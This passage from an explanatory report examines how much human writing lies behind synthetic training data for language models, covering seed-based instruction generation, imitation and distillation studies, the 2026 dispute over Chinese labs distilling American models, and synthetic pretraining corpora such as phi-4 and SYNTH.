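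Magpie doesn't need a person to write example tasks or list topics. But it depends on an aligned model, one that has already been through instruction tuning and usually preference training, and it generates data from what the model learned in that training. Magpie's developers used Llama 3 Instruct models. *SEDI-Instruct* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes the 8-billion-parameter version as the product of 10 million manually collected instructions and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Magpie therefore depends on far more human instruction data than Self-Instruct did, even though it needs no seeds.

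#### Persona Hub

Persona Hub, which researchers at Tencent released in 2024, uses imaginary people to vary its synthetic data. A model takes a web page and describes someone who might write or read it. For a page about hive diseases, that might be a beekeeper who worries about losing colonies over the winter. The pipeline then prompts a model to write something for that persona, such as a maths problem the beekeeper might face. With a billion personas, the same short request can produce a vast number of different problems.

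Personas replace hand-written example tasks. Web text is still an input, but each page is reduced to a one- or two-line description, whereas backtranslation keeps a whole passage. The generator supplies the rest from its training. People also still write the request that goes with each persona.

*From Real to Synthetic* (2025) tests how much web documents add to synthetic instructions. Its full method links each new instruction to a document, a likely user and that user's motive. For comparison, the researchers had Llama 3 70B Instruct write new instructions from examples of real human instructions alone. A model trained on 100,000 of these did worse than one trained on 100,000 document-based instructions, and a different way of choosing the human examples made little difference. Documents about mathematics and code were especially helpful for reasoning. Even a strong generator with good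 human examples seems to benefit from more human text, at least as a source of subjects.

### Human judgment inside the grader

People can also affect a synthetic dataset without writing any of it. For example, models generated nearly all of the instruction-tuning and preference data for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (2024). People annotated the rest, and some of their annotations were used to train the reward model that judged the generated answers.

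The human share of such a dataset is a poor measure of human influence. Suppose people make 5,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on them scores a million generated answers. The comparisons are only about half a percent of all the examples, but they help determine which generated answers the developer keeps.

Human judgments can also sit behind feedback that researchers call automated. Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, reused the 175 Self-Instruct seeds with three smaller open models. They added a step of reinforcement learning in which each generated example earned the reward

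r = 0.0078 Rew − 0.4421 Und + 0.3212 Nat + 0.1520 Coh − 0.0274

Und, Nat and Coh are another model's ratings of how understandable, natural and coherent the text is. Rew is the score from an Open Assistant reward model trained on people's rankings. Its small weight doesn't show that it matters less, because the four scores may have different ranges. People's earlier rankings still shaped the new examples, although no person rated the examples themselves. With 15,000 generated instructions, the extra step raised ROUGE-L scores of around 6 by only 0.12 to 0.17 points.

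### A recipe with a full seed list

Many developers say little about their seeds, but *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) lists all of the ones it used. The study compared ten teacher models in six languages (Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese) and generated more than 1.4 million examples from 139,209 seeds, about ten for each seed.

The list shows how hard it has become to say what counts as a human seed. Some sources are clearly human, such as the 7,473 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The largest source, with 36,319 seeds, is WildChat, which contains human requests and ChatGPT's replies. Another 34,898 come from EuroBlocks, whose developers had models write instructions from documents and translate existing examples, and 10,000 come from Magpie. Models largely produced both EuroBlocks and Magpie, which together supply nearly a third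 of the seeds.

The Tagalog part of the project has an even longer chain of sources. Of its 12,488 seeds, 10,000 come from a translated version of Alpaca's data. The 175 tasks from 2022 were used to generate Alpaca's examples, which were then machine-translated into Tagalog and used as seeds for another teacher model.

Miranda and colleagues used the seeds in three ways. A teacher could write a new request and answer after seeing a few examples, translate an English request and answer it, or simply answer an existing request. They scored each method on the quality of the generated data and how much the student improved. Writing new requests from examples was the best method with all three teachers in German, but with none of them in Arabic or Indonesian. The researchers suspect that the German seeds were better, which would mean that a pipeline depends most on its seeds when the teacher writes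 new requests.

Human text from pretraining also seemed to matter. Teachers tended to do better in languages that made up a larger share of Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Six languages are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. A teacher can't easily make up for a shortage of human writing in a language by generating more text.

### Do few seeds mean little dependence?

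Self-Instruct's ratio of 300 instructions to one seed makes the human contribution look negligible. How much the result depends on the seeds is a separate question from how much it depends on people in other ways.

More seeds seem to help. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset of 5 million programming tasks from two sets of seeds. One contained 25,443 questions from programming contests. The other contained 1.43 million tasks that a model wrote after reading Python functions from the code-sharing site GitHub. The pipeline then altered and combined these seeds to make new tasks. It kept only about 3.4 tasks per seed, a far lower ratio than Self-Instruct's. Larger seed sets produced better programming models, and each kind of seed improved the results.

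That experiment is better evidence for the value of varied seeds than of human-written ones, because models wrote about 98% of the seeds, though from programmers' code. According to Wang and colleagues, variety matters because a generator is more likely to write programming tasks when its prompt contains some. A kind of task missing from the seeds may then be rare in the output, even if the generator could do it well.

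Replacing human seeds with generated ones doesn't necessarily do harm. Kim and colleagues began with Self-Instruct's seeds and scored each one by the share of instructions that passed the filter, among those generated from prompts containing it. If 30 instructions came from prompts containing a seed and 25 passed, its score was 0.83. During the run, they replaced low-scoring seeds with generated instructions that had a large effect on the student's training.

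Across four benchmarks, the average score rose from 46.1 with ordinary Self-Instruct to 46.9. The paper's reported gain of 5.2% is an average of relative improvements, and it comes mostly from one benchmark where the score rose from 4.6 to 5.4. Kim and colleagues also loosened the filter and changed how they grouped examples for training, so the new seeds may not have caused the improvement. Still, replacing some of the human seeds did not visibly hurt performance. The replacements also depended on human work, since they were derived from the original seeds.

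The choice of generator made a much bigger difference than updating the seeds. Kim and colleagues repeated both methods with the same starting seeds but replaced OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct. With ordinary Self-Instruct, the student's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 50.9, and its scores on the other three benchmarks fell too. Updating the seeds with the original generator had changed the MMLU score by only 0.1.

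A pipeline that depends only slightly on its particular seeds can therefore still depend heavily on human data, because most of that data reaches it through the generator. Kim and colleagues count 10 million human instructions in the training data of even the weaker generator, or about 57,000 for each of the 175 seeds.

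## Can a model gain a stronger model's abilities by imitating its answers?

In early 2023, many people thought a model could gain a stronger model's abilities by imitating its answers. Alpaca had learned from text-davinci-003's answers. Vicuna, a similar model, had learned from ChatGPT conversations, and its developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If they were right, anyone could benefit from OpenAI's human corpus and paid annotation for the price of some queries.

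Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training imitation models. They finetuned three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data.

### A good copy of ChatGPT's manner

Most of the data came from conversations that users had posted online. The researchers took about 50,000 from ShareGPT, a chat-sharing website, and 10,000 from public Discord channels. Another 27,000 ChatGPT answers came from an academic dataset. People had written most of the questions for their own purposes, so the researchers got a varied set of human prompts without paying for them.

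About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. GPT-4's ratings were similar.

The results on standard tests were very different. The researchers tested academic knowledge, programming, and factual recall, using Natural Questions, a set of questions about subjects covered in Wikipedia, for the last. Broad imitation didn't improve on the base model in any of these areas, and more imitation data sometimes lowered the scores.

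The crowd workers had responded mostly to style. Gudibande and colleagues compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, and used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough upper limit on how similar the answers could be.

| | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
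| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

When asked how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, improves on an older one, the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without a technical background would probably not notice. The researchers had also removed programming prompts because crowd workers can't judge them reliably, so the 70% figure excludes programming, one of the areas where the models had failed to improve.

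Copying style had some value. The imitation models wrote less toxic text than LLaMA and learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does. OpenAI had trained that behaviour into ChatGPT at considerable expense, and the imitation models picked up much of it from a modest amount of text.

### Six thousand trivia questions

Gudibande and colleagues also tried a much narrower kind of imitation. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, showed ChatGPT five of them at a time, and had it write 6,000 similar ones. Training on these worked far better than training on the broad mixture:

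| Base model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Trivia imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on the same test, so the 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT, and the smaller model closed 5 points of its 14-point gap.

Some of this gain probably comes from format. The test accepts only answers that match the reference exactly, and the 6,000 generated answers were a few words long, whereas the broad data taught the models to chat. The same difference may explain part of the drop after broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training data conflicted with the tests.

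*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* attributes the gap mainly to ChatGPT having absorbed far more knowledge and skill from the web than LLaMA had. It argues that a small set of answers, perhaps a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus, can't reasonably be expected to make up the difference. In the paper's view, a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and finetuning mainly teaches it to use them.

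One of the ten seed questions asks who plays the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-O*, and the answer is Masi Oka. If the base model's pretraining data included the cast list, the example trains it to reply with only a name. If not, the example trains it to confidently give a plausible name, and it may then do the same for programmes its pretraining data didn't cover. Imitating a model that has learned more facts can therefore encourage guessing.

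Larger base models scored steadily higher on the tests, while more imitation data did not help. This is only indirect evidence about human text, because the researchers used size as a stand-in for base model quality. The two LLaMA models learned from the same collection of text, and the larger one retained more of it. ChatGPT's pretraining data is also unknown and may have included some of the test questions.

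Still, imitation could replace much of the human annotation that had taught ChatGPT how to behave, though not the human-written web text that had given it its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a developer with an equally good base model could copy another company's assistant without paying for annotation.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output, and these improved much more than LLaMA had by imitating ChatGPT.

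The most useful comparison is between two copies of the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one on R1's answers and the other by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the first scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and the second scored 47.0%. Both copies had the same pretraining, so the human text they were pretrained on can't explain the difference.

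A better reinforcement learning method reduces the gap only slightly. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system that reached 50% from the same base model in half as many steps.

| Training given to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, basic version from *DAPO* | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek | 47 |
| Reinforcement learning, full DAPO system | 50 |
| Training on R1's answers | 72.6 |

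The contest has only 30 problems, so DAPO beat DeepSeek's version by about one problem, and the distilled model beat DAPO by nearly seven. The distilled model scored about 7 points below R1 itself, which scored 79.8% and is built on a base model with 671 billion parameters.

R1 was trained with human help that reached the student only through R1's finished text. Its base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then trained it on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, "human-aligned" style, along with problems whose answers a program could check. For tasks without a reliable automatic check, people created training examples. DeepSeek also used 66,000 comparisons of answers to train a reward model for helpfulness. It took the prompts from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them, and used its own DeepSeek-V3 model to judge the answers.

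Three differences may explain why this worked so much better than imitating ChatGPT. R1's text includes its working, with checks and false starts, and a student can reuse a way of checking an equation on a new problem, whereas knowing the cast of one television series doesn't help with another. The goal was also narrower, since a student trained on reasoning and tested on mathematics is more like the trivia model than the broad copies of ChatGPT. Finally, Qwen2.5-32B was a much stronger base than LLaMA 13B. The two studies differed in all three ways at once, so they don't show which difference mattered most.

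### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

Some developers got good results from very little teacher text. s1 and LIMO, both from early 2025, each used about 1,000 examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used 920 and found that this could beat reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Its examples were whatever R1 wrote when given every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023.

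R1 solved 85.4% of the problems, and the researchers kept the failures too, so roughly 134 of the 920 examples ended in a wrong answer. Since the method still worked, the examples probably taught the student how to approach a hard problem more than they taught it particular results. People wrote all the problems, over four decades of contests.

Nine hundred examples can't teach a model algebra, geometry and number theory from scratch, so the student must have learned most of that already. The boosted sentences that Liu and colleagues found in LIMO-v2's correct answers also suggest this.

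DeepSeek gives a similar explanation for R1. Its base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so it could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. A short calculation shows why this matters. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question and scored each attempt relative to the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r₁₆) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r₁₆)

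Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If all 16 attempts get the same reward because they are all wrong, none stands out and the model learns nothing about solving that question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This comes to 1.6% when p is 0.1%, 15% when p is 1%, and 81% when p is 10%. A base model trained on very little mathematics would waste nearly all its attempts. In the DAPO system, skipping questions where the attempts all succeed or all fail raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%.

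A few hundred examples from a teacher can raise p before reinforcement learning begins, but probably only if the base model can follow the steps. The trivia experiment gives this some support, since the same 6,000 questions added 7 points to the larger LLaMA model and 5 to the smaller one. To test it directly, researchers could pretrain two models that are identical except that one sees no mathematics or code, then train both on the same 920 examples.

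Counting only the examples in the final step may also understate the amount of imitation. DeepSeek says it pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. LLaMA came out only three months after ChatGPT, so it can have been trained on very little ChatGPT text before the imitation experiments, but a base model from 2024 or later has probably been trained on a lot.

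### American models and Chinese developers

The value of imitation became a matter of political dispute in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic later also accused Alibaba, according to the think tank SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026).

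| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning with tools, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies |

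These exchanges could supply more than answers to copy. Anthropic says the developers wanted either good responses for direct training or large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Claude may therefore have replaced people who would otherwise have written problems or judged solutions. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude release within 24 hours, which suggests it valued the newest model highly.

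In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026), Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is at least a thousand times the 150 million tokens in the largest dataset of the 2023 imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues, and 1–3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Gudibande and colleagues had thought that broadly imitating ChatGPT would need a dataset much closer in size to those used in pretraining, so the limits they found may not apply here.

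But a token in an exchange may not become training data. Lambert notes that developers often use many tokens to clean or refine existing material and keep only a little of the result. Adding another model's answers to the training data can even make a student model worse. Anthropic's measurement of how much the companies used Claude therefore doesn't establish how much their models improved.

The US government made a stronger claim in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The advisory adds StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies in the table. It states that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that this made their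 development faster and cheaper.

The advisory infers from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. This is weak evidence, because a company can use a method heavily without owing most of its progress to it. The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1 and could only have affected later versions.

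In November, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. Job advertisements and software for automating distillation suggest that the practice has spread well beyond universities.

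These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, and they often describe exactly what a developer did. They are much weaker evidence of how far the leading Chinese models depend on it. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

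### How much did the American models contribute?

Western developers also train their models on the work of better-informed teachers, but more often those teachers are people who are paid for it. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor hire specialists in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and AI developers buy the results. OpenAI worked with professionals in a similar way on GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese developer that trains on an American model's answers gets some of this expertise indirectly, for much less than it would cost to hire the experts. The expertise then counts as synthetic data, although it counted as human data at the American company.

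On this view, Chinese developers distil to save money and could pay Chinese experts for similar work if they had to. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers can give it a good start but can't replace those attempts. DeepSeek showed that such a start isn't strictly necessary by training R1-Zero without any worked examples, and Microsoft set out to develop reasoning independently in MAI-Thinking-1.

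Lambert reaches a similar conclusion in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*. Distillation mostly helps early on, when a developer wants to introduce a new kind of reasoning or enter an unfamiliar subject. The developer still has to do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning afterward. Lambert thinks distillation's share of the final performance has fallen as reinforcement learning has grown. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and some open projects have struggled to improve their results by switching to a stronger one.

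Lambert and the US agencies disagree about Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model. The agencies' advisory states that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks the release dates make any effect from Fable 5 unlikely. Both may be partly right, since Moonshot could have collected the data and still gained little from it in K3.

There is also good evidence on the other side. In the Qwen2.5-32B comparison, the model trained on a strong teacher's answers scored over 20 points higher than the best reinforcement learning result. DeepSeek could produce such a teacher because it had a very large base model and enough computing power to train it. A developer without those would find a strong outside teacher much harder to replace. Just Security, a US law and policy publication, argues from the American companies' disclosures that China's apparent efficiency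 gains did not come from engineering alone.

Chinese developers also have limited access to advanced chips. When they query an American model, the American company's chips do the heavy computation needed to generate the answer. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team could then reuse the result of one costly query many times. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial overall, but describes it as a shortcut to more computing power and says it can improve particular skills very substantially. Those improvements would matter most to a company that hasn't yet built its own training process for the skill.

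Comparing Chinese and American models' scores doesn't settle the argument. SCSP estimated the US lead from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the agencies, several companies were distilling American models heavily while the lead grew. This counts against the idea that access to American models alone determines how fast Chinese models improve, but the lead might have grown even more without that access. SCSP accepts that benchmarks can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

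It also isn't clear that a student must stay behind its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and believes that distillation from Opus was a large part of the reason. A student can combine what it gets from a teacher with newer data, other teachers and its own reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues, however, expected the teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) also describes a White House memo from April, which said that foreign copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of American models.

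American models have probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of time and money, especially in programming and tool use, but the public evidence doesn't support calling them the main source of Chinese progress.

### What would happen if access ended?

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups, which have their own data. It also predicts that a Chinese data industry would meet the new demand, much as American suppliers serve American developers.

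Cutting off Chinese developers would show how much they gain from continued access to American models. If their progress slowed sharply in programming but not in mathematics, for example, that would suggest they had relied on American models mostly for programming. Any slowdown would take a while to appear, because the developers would keep the text they had already collected and the models they had trained on it.

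They could also use open models as teachers, as American developers already do with Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began its finetuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Kimi learned from American models, as the US agencies say, then some of the work of American experts may have reached Inkling through Kimi.

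The effect on Chinese progress would be much weaker evidence of how much that progress depends on people. Suppose a company has been collecting 100,000 worked chemistry answers a year from Claude (the numbers here are invented) and loses access. It could hire 500 chemists to write 200 answers each. It could hire 20 chemists to write problems with checkable answers, and let its model learn from its own attempts. Or it could get the answers from an open model and hire nobody. Its next model might score the same in all three cases, although the amount of new human work would be very different.

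A slowdown would be just as hard to interpret, because the company might have too few chemists or too few chips. To find out how much human work Claude's answers had been replacing, researchers would need to know what the company bought instead, including how many hours of expert work and how much computing time. All three versions of the company would also still start from a base model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which a cut-off would not affect.

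## How much human writing lies behind synthetic pretraining text?

A model gets most of its human writing during pretraining, but developers now use models to generate part of the pretraining text. How much human writing lies behind the generated text depends heavily on what developers give the generating model, from a bare topic to a whole web page. Microsoft's phi series of small models, which began in 2023, includes examples of both extremes.

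### Generated textbooks

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used GPT-3.5 to generate just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks for it, plus 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. They varied the topic and intended reader from prompt to prompt to keep the textbooks from repeating each other.

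People had written roughly six-sevenths of phi-1's training text. These 6 billion tokens came from public code and from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers selected them from more than 35 billion tokens of this material. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their value to a student, and the researchers used the ratings to train a small classifier to choose which files to keep.

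Tests on a smaller model suggest that this selection mattered more than the textbooks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the smaller model solved 12.2% after training on the unfiltered code and 17.7% after training on the selected code. Adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1%. The exercises had a much larger effect, though they asked for short Python functions, as HumanEval does. The full-sized model scored 29% before training on the exercises and 50.6% afterwards, slightly above the 47% scored by GPT-3.5, which had written them.

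Phi-1.5 relied more on synthetic text than phi-1 did. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that its developers chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens from them, or about a million tokens per topic. The only human-written text in the training set was the 6 billion tokens of code reused from phi-1. A topic is only a few words long, so nearly every fact in the new text had to come from the generating model's training. For Cosmopedia, the open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories from prompts that the developers derived from web pages.

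### Phi-4 and its human seeds

By phi-4 (2024), Microsoft had gone back to using a lot of human writing, much of it as seeds. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give this mixture for about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
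| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The 40% share therefore comes from 290 billion tokens that the model trained on almost 14 times. (Abdin and colleagues also mention about 400 billion synthetic tokens, a separate, unweighted count.) Together, the rewritten pages and other synthetic text make up 55% of what phi-4 trained on but only 18% of the unique tokens, which were mostly human writing.

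The synthetic text also started from human writing. The developers built 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, each from its own set of seeds. The seeds included passages from web pages, books and code, and questions from forums and other websites. For some datasets, a model found a chain of reasoning in a book or scientific paper and turned it into questions and answers. For others, the developers applied instruction backtranslation to existing code.

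Abdin and colleagues found clean human text "absolutely crucial" as a seed for synthetic data, because even small errors in it could badly damage the documents a model derived from it. They also collected tens of millions of human-written questions, which were substantially more effective than synthetic ones in their tests. Using a model to rewrite these into additional questions brought smaller gains. The answers mattered less, and where a question had no accurate solution, they generated several answers and used the most common one.

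#### Beating the teacher

The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science (GPQA) and competition mathematics (MATH), but not on most other tests. Gudibande and colleagues had expected a teacher's ability to roughly limit its student's.

| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 90.6 |
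| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the mathematics result. Phi-4 also did better than much larger models on American school contests held in November 2024, after Microsoft had collected the training data.

A student can outperform its teacher partly because developers don't have to train it on the teacher's typical answer. Suppose a teacher gets a question right 60% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts, at least three are correct about 68% of the time, so a student trained on the majority answer learns from more accurate answers than the teacher usually gives. This only helps with questions the teacher usually gets right. If the teacher is right 40% of the time, at least three of the five attempts are correct only about 32% of the time. Phi-4's developers also ran generated code to test it, and the human-written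 problems and books gave the student material that didn't come from GPT-4o.

None of this helps much with facts. Asking the teacher for a village's population five times doesn't help if the teacher never learned it, and a small student can store less of what the teacher does know. The SimpleQA gap is probably larger than the gap in knowledge, because part of phi-4's later training dealt with questions it couldn't answer. But an earlier experiment also showed a weakness in facts. The developers trained a 13-billion-parameter model without any ordinary web pages and compared it with phi-3, which had seen many. The new model scored 4.9 points higher on MATH but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the trivia deficit shrank to 7.7 points, evidently because the rewritten pages kept many of the facts.

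### How rephrasing works

WRAP, a 2024 method, is one of the simplest ways to rephrase web pages. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it as follows.

1. Take ordinary web pages from RedPajama, an open collection with little filtering.
2. Give each page to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a request to rewrite it, for example as questions and answers.
3. Mix the results with ordinary web pages, so that 40% of the training tokens are rewritten and 60% are not.
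4. Pretrain a new model on the mixture.

The main changes in Nemotron-CC were a classifier that first selects high-quality pages and prompts for a wider range of formats, including multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and logical problems.

Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI, which sells data curation, trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens from each source and averaged their scores on 14 tests. Web pages alone gave 56.6, Cosmopedia 58.6, WRAP 58.4, the best part of Nemotron-CC 61.1, and the team's own method, BeyondWeb, 63.7. BeyondWeb started from different pages, so its lead can't be credited to its rewriting method alone.

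Another experiment tested how large the rewriting model needs to be. A one-billion-parameter student model trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus 10 billion tokens of rewrites of that text. A baseline student trained on the original text twice.

| Rewriting model | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 47.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 48.8 |
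| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 49.2 |

Increasing the rewriter's size from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters added 1.5 points, but increasing it from 3 billion to 8 billion added only 0.4. General ability didn't predict rewriting ability. Of four models from different developers, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest general test scores but produced the best training text. The rewriter evidently doesn't need to know much about the subject, because the page supplies the facts. However, the students were small and the tests fairly easy, so the results may not show what a stronger rewriter can do.

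Rewriting also makes poor pages more useful. When the second 10 billion tokens came from random web pages, the student scored 45.6 with the original pages and 48.6 with rewritten versions. It scored 49.2 with rewritten versions of the good pages, even though those pages were already in the training set.

Rephrasing is now common in training data for large models. *It's All Training* (2026) lists technical reports for recent models that rely on some form of it, including MiniMax-M1, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Arcee's Trinity Large. Maini and colleagues add Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5, but say only that the developers reported substantial use of rephrasing, meaningful gains from it, or both.

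### A corpus grown from 58,698 Wikipedia articles

Phi-4 still trained directly on trillions of human-written tokens. *It's All Training*, by researchers at the French company Pleias and several universities, tests whether a developer can train a model without them. Their corpus, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion synthetic tokens, most of them generated from about 80 million tokens of seed text.

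The main seeds are 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 come from Wikipedia's "vital articles", a list of important subjects that volunteers maintain. The researchers used every section of the 10,000 most important articles, but only the introductions of the other 40,000. The remaining 8,698 articles cover law, medicine and chemistry. The researchers also added 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly about cooking.

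The pipeline has two stages. In the first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes examples that teach smaller models to do the work. One of these is a query generator, which the researchers tuned from Gemma 3 12B, an open base model from Google. Another learns to write reasoning and answers. In the second stage, these models generate the corpus:

1. The query generator receives a seed passage and randomly chosen settings, such as the type of question, its difficulty and the kind of user. It writes a question to fit. In 20% of cases, the question should lead to a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer.
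2. A search tool finds a closely related paragraph from another seed.
3. The reasoning model reads the question and both passages and writes a short chain of reasoning, including symbols for how certain it is, followed by an answer.
4. Other pipelines add arithmetic, creative writing, editing, multiple-choice questions and answers that cite sources.

The pipeline uses each passage for 100 questions. The finished corpus has about 78 million examples averaging roughly 1,000 tokens each, which is how it can be a thousand times as long as its seeds.

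#### The results

The researchers pretrained several models on SYNTH alone, including one with 600 million parameters trained on 158 billion tokens. They skipped instruction tuning and reinforcement learning because the corpus was already written as questions and answers. The SYNTH models came close to Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, trailing it by 4.7 points on 22 multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on eight tests with open-ended questions. They did noticeably worse on tests that require broad knowledge of the web.

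The paper gives two ranges for the reduction in training tokens. The range in the abstract, 10–140 times fewer, is for a test of factual accuracy on Wikipedia subjects. It matches a comparison between the 350-million-parameter SYNTH model, trained on 200 billion tokens, and three models of similar size trained on 2 to 28 trillion. The range in the body, 80–700 times fewer, is for the general tests. It appears to compare a larger SYNTH model, trained on only 50 billion tokens, with models trained on 4 to 36 trillion. For the 600-million-parameter model and Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio is about 230.

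All of these ratios count only the tokens that the final models trained on. They leave out the text used to train Gemma, Gemini and the other models that helped generate SYNTH, so they are a poor guide to how much human writing the whole process needs.

For a better test of the data itself, the researchers trained two more 600-million-parameter models with the same design and number of training steps. One trained on English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times, and the other on a filtered collection of educational PDFs. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the researchers trained both on about 100 million more tokens of conversations and exam questions.

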